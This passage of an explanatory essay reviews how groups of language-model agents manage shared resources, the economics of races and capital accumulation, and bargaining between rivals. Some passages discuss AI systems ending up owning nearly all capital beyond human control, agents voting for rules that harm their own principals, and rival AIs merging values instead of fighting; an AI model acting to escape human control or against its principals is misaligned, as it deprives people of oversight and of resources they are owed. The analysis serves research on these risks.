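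A monthly discount factor of 0.83 is very low by financial standards, since it means valuing 10 units now as much as 12 next month. But the factor also has to account for the chance that the principal loses access to the pool. If that chance is 20% each month, d can't be higher than 0.8, and the principal's agent does better by taking everything.

The calculation assumes that a unit is worth the same however many an agent already has, that an emptied stock never recovers, and that coalition members keep their agreement. Its least safe assumption is that outsiders take only 10 units each. If outsiders take T units in total, the coalition can take only 50 − T without shrinking the stock, while a grab yields 100 − T. Restraint is then worth at least as much as a grab if d is at least 50 / (100 − T).

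If two outsiders facing a coalition of three raise their take from 10 to 15 each, the threshold rises from 0.63 to 0.71. At 20 each it is 0.83, and at 25 each the coalition would have to take nothing to save the stock. The coalition could threaten to empty the pool if the outsiders go above 10. But if its discount factor is 0.8 and they go to 15, it does better by cutting its take to 20 a month than by carrying out the threat, so outsiders who know this can exploit its patience by taking more.

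Restraint also depends on what an agent expects the others to do. If it expects them all to take as much as they can, it can't save the stock by taking only 10, so it should take as much as it can too.

### The first tests with language models

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated nearly the same situation in GovSim. Five copies of one language model shared a lake full of fish, a pasture or an unpolluted river. Each resource doubled every month, up to a maximum of 100 units. The agents chose their harvests privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. The resource collapsed if it fell below 5 units, and a run succeeded if it lasted 12 months.

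GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other eight models in the main results never succeeded, and most emptied the resource in the first month or two.

Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. In most conversations, they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. When the researchers stopped four of the better models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. But the agreements were fragile, and when a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

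Much of the problem seems to have been arithmetic. The models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time when asked on their own how much to harvest, and those that did better on such questions also made the resource last longer. Average survival rose by four months when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues connect this to the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but the sentence also included the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

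### Do newer models conserve better?

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the same lake with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In 72.5% of runs with plenty of fish and no special rules, the lake lasted 12 rounds and at least one agent was still fishing at the end. No model in GovSim did as well, but GovSim's scores were averaged over three resources, and its models did best with the lake.

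Whether agents preserve a shared resource can depend more on the setting than on the model. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120 that doubled each round up to that limit. GPT-4o, which had failed in almost half its GovSim runs, succeeded in all five runs here. Leaving money in the pool cost an agent little. Each $3 an agent took earned it $1, while each $3 it left earned every agent, itself included, $0.75 in the same round. In GovSim, an agent earned nothing from fish it left in the lake until it caught them later.

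A third study, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), made restraint harder and removed all communication. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each had to keep their own user supplied with electricity. The users generated some themselves, but together the agents needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve, which regrew fastest when it was half full.

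All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow by 11 kWh or more per round. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, the agents together needed to save about 1.8 kWh a night, for example by switching off some flexible demand. But the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The agents then had to buy expensive power from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

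Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested users would do at different discount factors. Such users would preserve the reserve even under scarcity if their factor were 0.94 or higher, but would drain it at 0.90. The models' results resembled those of users with a factor between 0.90 and 0.92, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. The models weren't necessarily impatient, since an agent that misunderstands how the reserve regrows would produce the same pattern.

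Under the worst scarcity, more reasoning effort helped Gemini but not the other two models. Gemini's reserve had been 46% below the half-full level on average, counting rounds above that level as zero. With more reasoning effort, this shortfall dropped to 10%.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that sophistication can even do harm. Seven very small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a service with limited capacity. When the service had room for fewer than about half of them, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest agents did. But the simplest agents chose at random, with a probability that made average demand exactly equal to capacity. The result shows that a well-chosen random rule can beat poor guesses, but it is little evidence about the effect of intelligence itself.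 However, Johnson also cites a test in which larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinated worse than small ones.

Agents can also use too little of a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence that a service could handle more work, yet left part of that capacity unused. Too many of them favoured the same options, and telling them how many others were competing did not solve the problem.

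Greater capability therefore helps agents work out a sustainable amount to take. There is much weaker evidence that it helps when an agent gains by taking more. Most of the newer models in these studies are small, cheap versions, so the best current models might do better.

### More users, or one powerful user

The formula n / (n + k) suggests that large groups of independent agents will find restraint hard, and Willis and colleagues found this in simulations. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for a shared resource, some selfish and some meant to benefit the group, and to turn them into code. Then 512 simulated users each chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users who had earned more.

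When the agents played in groups of 4, they got 91% of the greatest possible benefit. In groups of 64 they got 15%, and only 19% of users still chose the group-minded attitude. A small group sometimes consists entirely of group-minded agents, and others imitate their success. If half the population is group-minded, one in 16 groups of 4 will be entirely group-minded, but almost no groups of 64 will be. The simulated agents could not talk, identify one another or punish anyone, so the result shows what to expect without institutions.

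A single dominant user can be just as damaging. Borah changed the four-agent game so that one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss" with the same $30 limit as everyone else or a "king" that could take whatever remained. In one version the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The averages here cover the six models in the main results, with five runs each.

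| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 90% |
| One boss | 47% |
| One king | 23% |
| One king who can lie | 13% |

GPT-5's success rate fell from 100% among equals to 0% with a king, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. In one successful run, the GPT-4o king took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient selfish agent would. The newer model did worse here, which is another reason not to expect AI progress alone to solve the problem.

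If A owned most of the servers drawing on a shared power reserve, the other firms would mainly leave more for A by using less. They would need a limit on A's use before agreeing to limit their own.

### When there isn't enough for everyone

Rehm also let the agents write laws. After each harvest, an agent could propose a short program that set catch limits, imposed fines, moved fish between accounts or expelled a member. A checker tested the program and showed voters its immediate effects, and a majority could adopt it. Unlike the promises in GovSim, these laws took effect automatically.

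Each agent needed 7 fish a round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, the lake lasted and nobody starved in 75% of runs with laws, compared with 52.5% without them. The difference may be due to chance, since it is not significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, so it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Laws then made almost no difference, and only 2.5% of runs succeeded. The agents proposed laws to expel someone but voted them down. Across all versions, proposals to expel a named member passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for catch limits.

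The wording of the ballot affected the vote. Rehm replayed votes on a single expulsion law and found that it passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the expulsion correctly. An agent could vote for a rule that later cuts its own principal off from the pool. A principal might want to require its own approval for any rule that can remove it, even if the rule seems harmless today.

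Under the harshest scarcity, letting the agents reason for longer raised the success rate to 27.5%, but every success involved a smaller group. Separately, giving the agents a shared fund of 100 fish at the start also raised the rate to 27.5%, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The fund could cover a shortage of 7 fish a round for all 12 rounds, but the agents had to pass a law to spend it, and most groups didn't use it well enough to succeed. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate to only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

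### Rules from debate and rules from a search

Agents can write rules themselves, or someone can design rules for them in advance. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared the two in games with six copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the worst performer. In one condition, the agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten turns. In another, they received fixed rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised a set of rules and kept versions that scored well. In a third, they had no rules.

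In the first game, agents gathered materials on a grid and could also steal and attack. In the second, a *public goods game*, each agent had 10 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally. Agents in this game harm the group by giving too little, rather than by taking too much as with the fish stock.

In the third game, agents traded resources. Each agent held a private mix of grain, ore, timber, cloth and spice, and needed certain amounts of two of them. It could offer swaps to any other agent but couldn't see what the others needed. The table shows average scores, which combine output, survival and lack of conflict, with a maximum of about 0.6.

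| Game | No rules | Rules by debate | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Resource trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Searched rules worked clearly better in the first two games, but neither kind of rule helped with trading. The search produced sensible advice, such as accepting fair trades, announcing needs and never offering goods one doesn't have. But a swap's value depends on what both sides need, so agents still have to judge each offer. Agents without rules already met about 71% of their trading goals.

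The rules found by search were also rigid. In the public goods game, they required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens. When the researchers changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that contributing destroyed value, the agents kept contributing. They scored 0.48, below both the agents with no rules (0.51) and those that debated (0.54). A fixed catch limit has the same weakness if a fish stock starts to regrow more slowly.

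Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the search's success to punishment. One rule found by the search required agents to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than 10. No debating group proposed that members pay to punish one another. In 29 of 30 runs, these groups instead adopted penalties that they expected the system to impose, but nothing in the game did. However, the detailed results show that no agent spent a token on punishment in any public goods run. The threat of punishment may have made agents contribute, or the instruction to contribute 10 may have been enough. Rerunning the game without the punishment rule would settle the question.

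Rules are also easier to impose on six copies of one model than on agents with separate principals. If a rule costs a principal money, the principal can tell its agent to ignore it, and the agent can do so unless something outside the agent enforces the rule.

### Markets for scarce resources

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that designers could use markets to steer agents. It calls for trials but does not report any.

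Its first proposal builds on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent gets the same amount of a special currency and bids for things such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. The outcome should pass an *envy test*, meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. In the worked example, each of the five users might get 100 tokens a month to bid for 50 units. If they all want the resource equally, a unit costs 10 tokens and each user gets 10 units. If one user needs more this month and another needs less, more units go to the user who wants them more.

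An auction decides who gets the units but not how many are for sale. If the organiser sold 60 a month, the stock would still run out in the third month. Someone has to set a sustainable total first and stop anyone from taking units without buying them.

Whoever issues the tokens sets the budgets, and to make them equal, the issuer must decide who counts as a user. Otherwise, an owner with ten accounts could collect ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for instance through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. That would work for individuals, but it doesn't settle how many tokens a firm with 10,000 employees should get compared with a firm with ten. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that better agents may bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other way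 to be heard.

Agents can also easily undo equal budgets through side deals. Suppose A pays B $200 by bank transfer for B's 100 tokens. A now has 200 of the 500 tokens and can buy 20 units. Both may be happy, but wealth outside the auction again determines who gets more units. A ban on transferring tokens isn't enough, because B can buy 10 units and pass them on to A. The organiser would have to track who finally uses each unit, or accept resale and give up on equal access.

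The second proposal is to separate agents' markets from the human economy. Agents would trade in their own currency, and regulators would limit its exchange for ordinary money. The aim is to contain accidents like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents are only worth running if they affect the outside world.

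In such a market, the body that controls the exchange effectively sets the budgets. If it lets each firm convert unlimited dollars, the richest firm has the largest budget, and if it sets a cap, it has to decide how high. The paper proposes software that monitors transactions and freezes suspicious ones, with human experts for the hardest cases. The software can inspect only what is in the market's records. A and B already do business elsewhere, so they can settle a debt from the agents' market by adjusting the price of something else. Some designers of local currencies would forbid exchange altogether, which stops open conversion but not such disguised payments. Separating the market from the outside economy also doesn't by itself protect a resource inside the market.

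The third proposal is a market built around a public mission, such as saving water in a farming district. Agents would earn currency for work that advances the mission. A public body would choose the mission and fund the rewards, and Tomašev and colleagues want it to do so through a democratic process. They also list objections that such programmes can oversimplify a problem, favour chosen companies or organisations, and harm other goals.

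Paying for results also encourages deals that only appear to produce them. Suppose the district pays farms to pump less groundwater. Farm A cuts its pumping by 10 units and collects the reward, then buys 10 units from farm B, which is outside the scheme and pumps 10 more to supply them. The public has paid farm A, but the aquifer loses as much water as before. To prevent this, the district would have to limit pumping by every farm on the aquifer, including those outside the scheme.

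## Who acquires unclaimed resources, and who owns them in the end?

Things without an owner, such as unregistered web addresses, newly found mineral deposits or distant stars, often go to whoever claims them first, so agents have a reason to spend money on being first. Nobody has the authority to limit these claims the way a water district can limit pumping from its aquifer. Once everything has an owner, shares change more slowly, as some owners save and others spend.

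### What a race costs

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of everything they spend, as in a lottery where each dollar buys one ticket. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. If one rival spends x and all of them together spend X, that rival can expect to gain

V × x / X − x

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x) / X², so it should keep spending until V × (X − x) / X² has fallen to 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so X = nx, and the solution is

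x = V(n − 1) / n² each, or X = V(n − 1) / n in total

For a prize of $100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain | Each gets from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 | $20 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 | $10 |

Two rivals together spend half the prize's value competing for it, and ten spend nine tenths. Software agents make it easier to enter such a race, so they may increase the total waste even if each one spends less.

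The rivals could save all of this by agreeing on a division beforehand. The agreement would have to be enforceable, because if everyone else stays out, a rival who breaks it can win the whole prize with a single dollar. It would also have to deal with newcomers, who may enter just to be paid for leaving. And an equal split won't satisfy everyone if the rivals are unequal. If one of two rivals gets four times as much for its money, it can expect $64 from the race and the other only $4. Both would gain from a deal that gave the stronger one between $64 and $96, with the exact figure depending on their bargaining power.

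The formula counts all spending as waste, so it overstates the waste in some races. Companies racing to find a mineral deposit, for example, may develop better drills along the way. The formula understates the waste when the biggest spender always wins, instead of just having the best chance, because equal rivals then together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average.

### A race for the stars

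The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, studied a much longer race, in which civilisations settle space. He wanted to know whether such a race could explain why we see no sign of anyone else. In his model, colonists travel in "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. He assumes that:

- whoever lands first at an oasis owns it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place that nobody has reached;
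- colonies decide for themselves, and their values differ or can change;
- the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to take over the frontier;
- technology has stopped improving.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flight between stars takes 100 years and only one seed in 1,024 survives it. A new colony has enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. After 100 years it can launch 1,024 seeds, of which one survives on average. Its descendants therefore advance by one star every 200 years without becoming more numerous.

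Another colony waits 110 years and can then launch twice as many seeds. Its descendants double each generation, but they take 210 years to advance one star. After 4,200 years they have advanced 20 stars while the faster line has advanced 21, so they find the next star taken.

The frontier therefore belongs to colonists who use everything they produce to move faster, even if few colonists wanted to do so at the start. Those who fall behind inherit the same values, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting societies. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that support only slow growth go unused, which might be why the sky looks empty.

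Patient colonists can avoid this by racing as fast as everyone else and using their resources for other purposes once the race is over. Their ships only have to carry an instruction to stop racing at some point, which adds almost no weight. Software that checks its copies for errors could preserve the instruction over many generations, so values might change less than Hanson assumes. The strategy requires the race to end, which it does because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

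Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also doubts that settlers would waste much. If they can fly directly to other galaxies, they need few generations to get everywhere, so selection has little time to act. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a ship can safely travel, so beyond some point more fuel brings no advantage. Assuming technology that can turn matter into energy, he calculates that the fuel would be a tiny part of the resources the settlers could reach. The exception is a race between groups already at the speed limit, who may keep launching extra ships because each one adds a chance of winning, as in a Tullock contest. This can use up any amount of resources.

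Sandberg also asks which of two groups would win a race for resources. If each can see the other's plans, the richer group wins everything, because it can send faster ships to the same places. But a poorer group can win if it collects resources nearby first and the richer group doesn't. In one of his examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it arrives after 214. The richer group would have arrived first if it had done the same.

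These calculations concern technology that nobody has, and they differ mainly in how many generations the race lasts. Sandberg warns that groups must agree on ground rules before they lose contact, because nobody can enforce rules afterwards. Hanson (2008) likewise argues that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

Hanson suggested in 1998 that similar models might describe companies moving into new kinds of products. His assumption about property fits that case less well, because courts can enforce patents and contracts.

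### Why patient owners end up with the capital

Patience matters in a different way once resources have owners. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980) proved in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* that such an economy has this division once it has settled down.

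The argument compares the return on capital with each owner's *discount rate*, which is how much less the owner values a benefit for each year of delay. A rate of 3% a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.97. An owner adds to its capital as long as the return is higher than its discount rate, and spends its capital if the return is lower. As savers add more machines, each new one is less useful, so the return falls until it reaches the lowest discount rate in the economy, say 1%. At that return, all the less patient owners prefer to spend what they have. They end up living on wages, which they keep only because the model doesn't let them borrow against future pay.

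In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger proved that the most patient household in their model owns all the capital after a finite time, whatever the starting point.

The speed of the process is easier to see if the return never falls. Suppose two owners start with $1 million each, earn 5% a year and have no wages. Both have *logarithmic utility*, which means that doubling their spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Owners like this spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their discount rate. The patient owner discounts at 1%, so its wealth grows by 4% a year. The impatient one discounts at 3%, so its wealth grows by 2%. After t years, the patient owner has

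e^(0.04t) / e^(0.02t) = e^(0.02t)

times as much as the impatient one, where e is about 2.718.

| Years | Patient owner ($ million) | Impatient owner ($ million) | Patient owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 100 | 55 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 230 | 9,900 | 99 | 99% |

The shares would be the same at any rate of return, because the return cancels out of the ratio. But the return determines whether the impatient owner becomes poorer. At 5%, it would be seven times richer after a century, although its share would have dropped to 12%. At 2%, it would lose about two thirds of its wealth in that time. Hayashi describes this second case as the general long-run result with a constant interest rate, in which some households' wealth grows without limit while others' shrinks towards zero.

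The patient owner becomes dominant later by spending less at first, $10,000 in the first year compared with the impatient owner's $30,000. Its spending doesn't overtake the impatient owner's for 55 years. Few people would wait that long for themselves, but a family, a foundation or a long-running AI agent might.

### What slows the process

A flat tax on wealth doesn't change the owners' shares by itself, because it shrinks both fortunes at the same rate, but dividing the revenue equally between them does. If the patient owner keeps spending 1% of its wealth a year and the impatient owner 3%, the patient owner's share stops rising at 81% under a 1% annual tax and at 71% under a 2% tax. But the impatient owner could borrow against its future payments from the government and spend the loan, which would undo the tax's protection of its share.

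A share that its owner can't sell or borrow against is safer, but it can still shrink relative to the economy. If the impatient owner's trust pays out everything it earns, it won't grow while others reinvest. To keep its share, the trust must reinvest some of its income or hold a claim to a fixed fraction of all capital, including capital that doesn't exist yet.

Insecure property makes owners less patient, as a shared stock does. A 2% chance each year of losing everything effectively adds two percentage points to an owner's discount rate. If only the patient owner faces this risk, it will spend as fast as the impatient one. If both face it, both save less, but the gap between them remains until a war or confiscation resets their shares.

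Heirs may be less careful than the person who built the fortune. If every second generation of the patient family discounted at 3%, the average gap would be one percentage point, and the family would need about 200 years instead of 100 to reach 88%. A single heir who spent half the fortune would set the family back 35 years.

New arrivals can also change the result. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, studies an economy that people keep entering without any wealth. When capital and labour can replace each other, the economy can settle into a state in which less patient people own capital too, or it can end as Ramsey predicted.

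### Owners that never tire of saving

An AI agent could avoid some of these limits. It doesn't grow old or leave its wealth to careless heirs, and it could follow the same savings rule for centuries. In the two-owner example, an agent that reinvested everything would overtake the 3% owner even faster and hold 88% of their combined wealth after 67 years.

But a delegated agent manages someone else's money, so its patience makes no difference if its principal wants to spend. The agent's patience matters if the principal gives up the right to withdraw the money, as the founder of a trust can, or if the law lets AI systems own property. It also isn't clear that current models are patient, since those in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues drained a scarce energy reserve.

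Most principals also have no reason to want endless saving, since wealth that nobody ever spends benefits nobody directly. But those who do want it will grow richer relative to everyone else. As at Hanson's frontier, a few agents with an unusual goal can end up with nearly everything because pursuing that goal increases their share.

### If machines can replace workers

Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

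They argue that inequality has been limited in the past because capital required workers to use it. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each falls and the value of labor rises. If robots can do all the work, more capital no longer requires more workers, so the return stays high and almost all income goes to those who own the machines.

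Inequality would then rise sharply even if everyone saved equally and earned the same return, because capital is distributed much less equally than wages. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. The highest recorded national figure for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push it to about 0.95.

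Wealth inequality would keep rising if some people saved more or earned higher returns than others. Trammell and Patel expect both, partly because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, so small investors can't buy their shares. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. In this scenario, a family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back by working.

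To stay ahead, owners need both patience and the right amount of risk. The *Kelly rule* maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even odds on something that happens 60% of the time. Under the rule, it stakes 20% of its wealth each time, and its wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If it stakes half, its average gain per bet is 10%, but that average comes from a few very lucky runs. In the long run, its wealth will almost certainly shrink by about 3% per bet.

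Trammell and Patel expect wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. They add that AI may make such commitments easier.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) agrees that automation could raise the share of income that goes to capital, but doubts that it would reach 100%. If people remain better at something, capital's share could reach 100% only if capital kept growing without limit relative to labour, and savers will add capital only while its return exceeds what they demand for waiting to spend their money. Shortages of land or energy could push the return below that level. Technological progress could do the same by making older machines obsolete. Suppose a machine earns 30% of its price each year and loses 20% of its value,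 leaving a return of 10%. If faster progress raises the loss to 28%, the return falls to 2%, and savers who want 3% stop buying machines. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 80%.

That is a strong reply to the claim that wages will become insignificant, but it has little bearing on who owns the capital. Becker's result already allows for falling returns and for wages. Workers could keep a third of all income, which would limit income inequality, while the most patient households owned every machine.

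The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country, because owners could otherwise invest elsewhere. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could reinvest all earnings in the one with lower taxes. If capital earned 5% a year, the holdings there would double in about a decade. At 100% a year, they would double in a year at most. Albrecht objects that as long as labour still matters, taxing capital means fewer machines per worker and so lower wages. Carroll and Young (2018) find something similar in a model where a tax on capital income pays for transfers. Workers lose, but inequality falls because owners lose more.

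Both objections apply before full automation, whereas Trammell and Patel are writing about the world after it. A government might reasonably keep such taxes low today and still prepare to raise them later, but the richest owners may have more political influence by then.

Other critics question whether people would own the capital at all. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises they leave unstated: humans survive, remain the main owners of capital and stay in control of their decisions, and everyone respects property claims of any size. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, since they would be the best investors. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson also finds it implausible that such capable systems would remain subject to human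 control and the property laws of 2025.

This objection is harder to answer than Albrecht's, because no savings model can show that courts will still enforce ownership. It also applies to less capable agents, since a principal that leaves every investment decision to software it can't check may legally own a fortune without controlling it.

Zvi also asks why extreme inequality would matter if even the poorest people were rich by today's standards. He thinks the best answer is that great wealth becomes political power. A small tax might keep everyone comfortable, but it wouldn't prevent that.

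### Refusing to buy from the better supplier

People who expect AI to end up with everything could try to keep their money among themselves. Two papers from 2026, with several authors in common, model when this would be rational.

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that the total amount of money is fixed and that sellers can spend what buyers pay them. They also assume that each agent chooses once and for all how to divide its spending, and cares only about its long-run average benefit.

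Suppose there are two agents and $1 in total. Each gets 10 units of benefit per dollar spent on its own products and 18 per dollar spent on the other's. If they buy only from each other, each holds half the money on average and gets 9 units per period. But if one of them starts buying only from itself, it eventually holds all the money and gets 10 units per period. Both therefore prefer to buy only from themselves. If both do this and each starts with half the money, each gets 5 units per period instead of 9.

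Cai and colleagues prove that two agents will trade in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Even then, not trading remains an equilibrium. With more agents, an AI will buy only from itself if it serves itself better than anyone else can. People who can gain something by trading with one another will then buy nothing from the AI, however good its products are.

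*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people, H1 and H2, an AI, and one unit of wealth. Whoever holds the wealth can spend it on one purchase per period. The table shows how much the buyer benefits.

| Buyer | From H1 | From H2 | From the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | – | 5 | 100 |
| H2 | 100 | – | 80 |
| AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

The AI always buys from itself. If H1 buys from the AI, it gets 100 once and never sees the money again. If H1 buys from H2, which then buys from H1, the money returns every second period. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth

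5 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 5 / (1 − γ²)

which is more than 100 if γ is above about 0.975. H1 then does better by refusing the AI's offer, although it is 20 times as good as H2's. H2 has no such dilemma, because H1 already offers it more than the AI does.

If a period is a year, the cutoff is a discount rate of about 2.6%. The patient owner from the earlier example would refuse to buy from the AI, while the impatient one would buy and lose its wealth. If a period is a month, both owners would refuse.

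The result depends heavily on the AI never buying anything from people. Suppose it instead passes a fraction q of its money back to H1 each period, and H1 always buys from it. In the long run, H1 holds q / (1 + q) of the money and gets 100 × q / (1 + q) per period, compared with an average of 2.5 from trading with H2. For an extremely patient H1, buying from the AI is better if q is more than 1/39, or about 2.6%, and the threshold is even lower for a less patient H1.

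The owners of today's AI systems easily spend that much on electricity, chips, staff and taxes. But the money has to reach the people who buy from the AI. A town whose residents pay a distant AI company may get little of it back, even if the company spends everything it earns.

Both papers also leave out ways people could respond. In the first, buyers can't stop buying from a partner that has stopped buying from them, though the threat of doing so could keep a trade going. Yang and colleagues leave strategies that depend on past behaviour to future work.

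The assumption that the money supply is fixed matters even more. If an AI accepted dollars and never spent them, people would have received its services without giving up any real goods. A central bank could issue more dollars, or prices among people could fall until the remaining dollars bought as much as before. People would lose something lasting only if they paid with land, company shares or other assets that nobody can print. If they held shares in the AI's owner, part of each payment could come back to them as a dividend.

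## Could agents with different values divide or merge instead of fighting?

If a few owners or AI systems may end up with nearly everything, rivals who expect to lose out have a reason to fight while they still can. But fighting usually destroys part of what they want, so all sides should do better by agreeing on a division beforehand.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses a dispute over $100 to show why two states can both prefer dividing it to fighting. Each state has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side $20. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. The acceptable splits depend on the odds of winning. If one state had an 80% chance, it would demand at least $60, and the other would accept anything above zero.

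*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to groups with different values. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most habitats. Suppose each group has a 50% chance of being the first to control an AI powerful enough to impose the group's wishes on the whole future. If winning is worth 100 to a group and losing is worth 0, racing has an expected value of 50 for each.

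The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. They would spare the large, majestic species and keep some of every kind. If both groups value this outcome at 60% of a complete victory, each gets 60% for certain instead of an expected 50%. Both gain because each can satisfy its most important wishes first and give up what matters less to it, so the deal would benefit them even if the race caused no damage. If the groups wanted exactly opposite things, they could gain only by avoiding the losses from a fight.

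Such a bargain isn't fair in any ordinary sense. A group with a 70% chance of winning would turn down a 60% share, and a group with no chance couldn't demand anything. Tomasik accepts that compromises favour the powerful and sees no way to avoid this.

This also gives rivals a reason to build up their strength before they negotiate. If they then divide the prize in proportion to what each spent on strength, they have the same incentives as in the contest from the previous section. Two equal rivals would avoid a war but still waste resources worth half the prize.

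### Dividing resources or merging aims

Rivals could also combine their aims. Blogger Scott Alexander's speculative post *The Hour I First Believed*, published on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day 2018, describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and another that wants to make thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war between them. In a *values handshake*, they replace themselves with a new AI that pursues both aims in a 60-40 mix.

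Merging helps when some resources suit one aim better than the other. Suppose there are 100 tonnes each of red and blue ore. A tonne of red ore makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a tonne of blue ore makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. The merged AI counts each paperclip as 0.6 points and each thumbtack as 0.4. A tonne of red ore is then worth 1.2 points as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, while a tonne of blue ore is worth 0.6 as paperclips and 0.8 as thumbtacks. The merged AI therefore makes paperclips from all the red ore and thumbtacks from all the blue.

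| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average, ignoring damage | 180 | 120 |
| Each ore divided 60-40 | 180 | 120 |
| Merged AI | 200 | 200 |

Two separate AIs could get the same result by trading. After they divided the ore, the paperclip AI would swap its 60 tonnes of blue for the other's 40 tonnes of red. Merging saves them from finding and negotiating every swap. It also lets them deal with third parties as a single agent, and leaves no separate partner that could break the agreement later.

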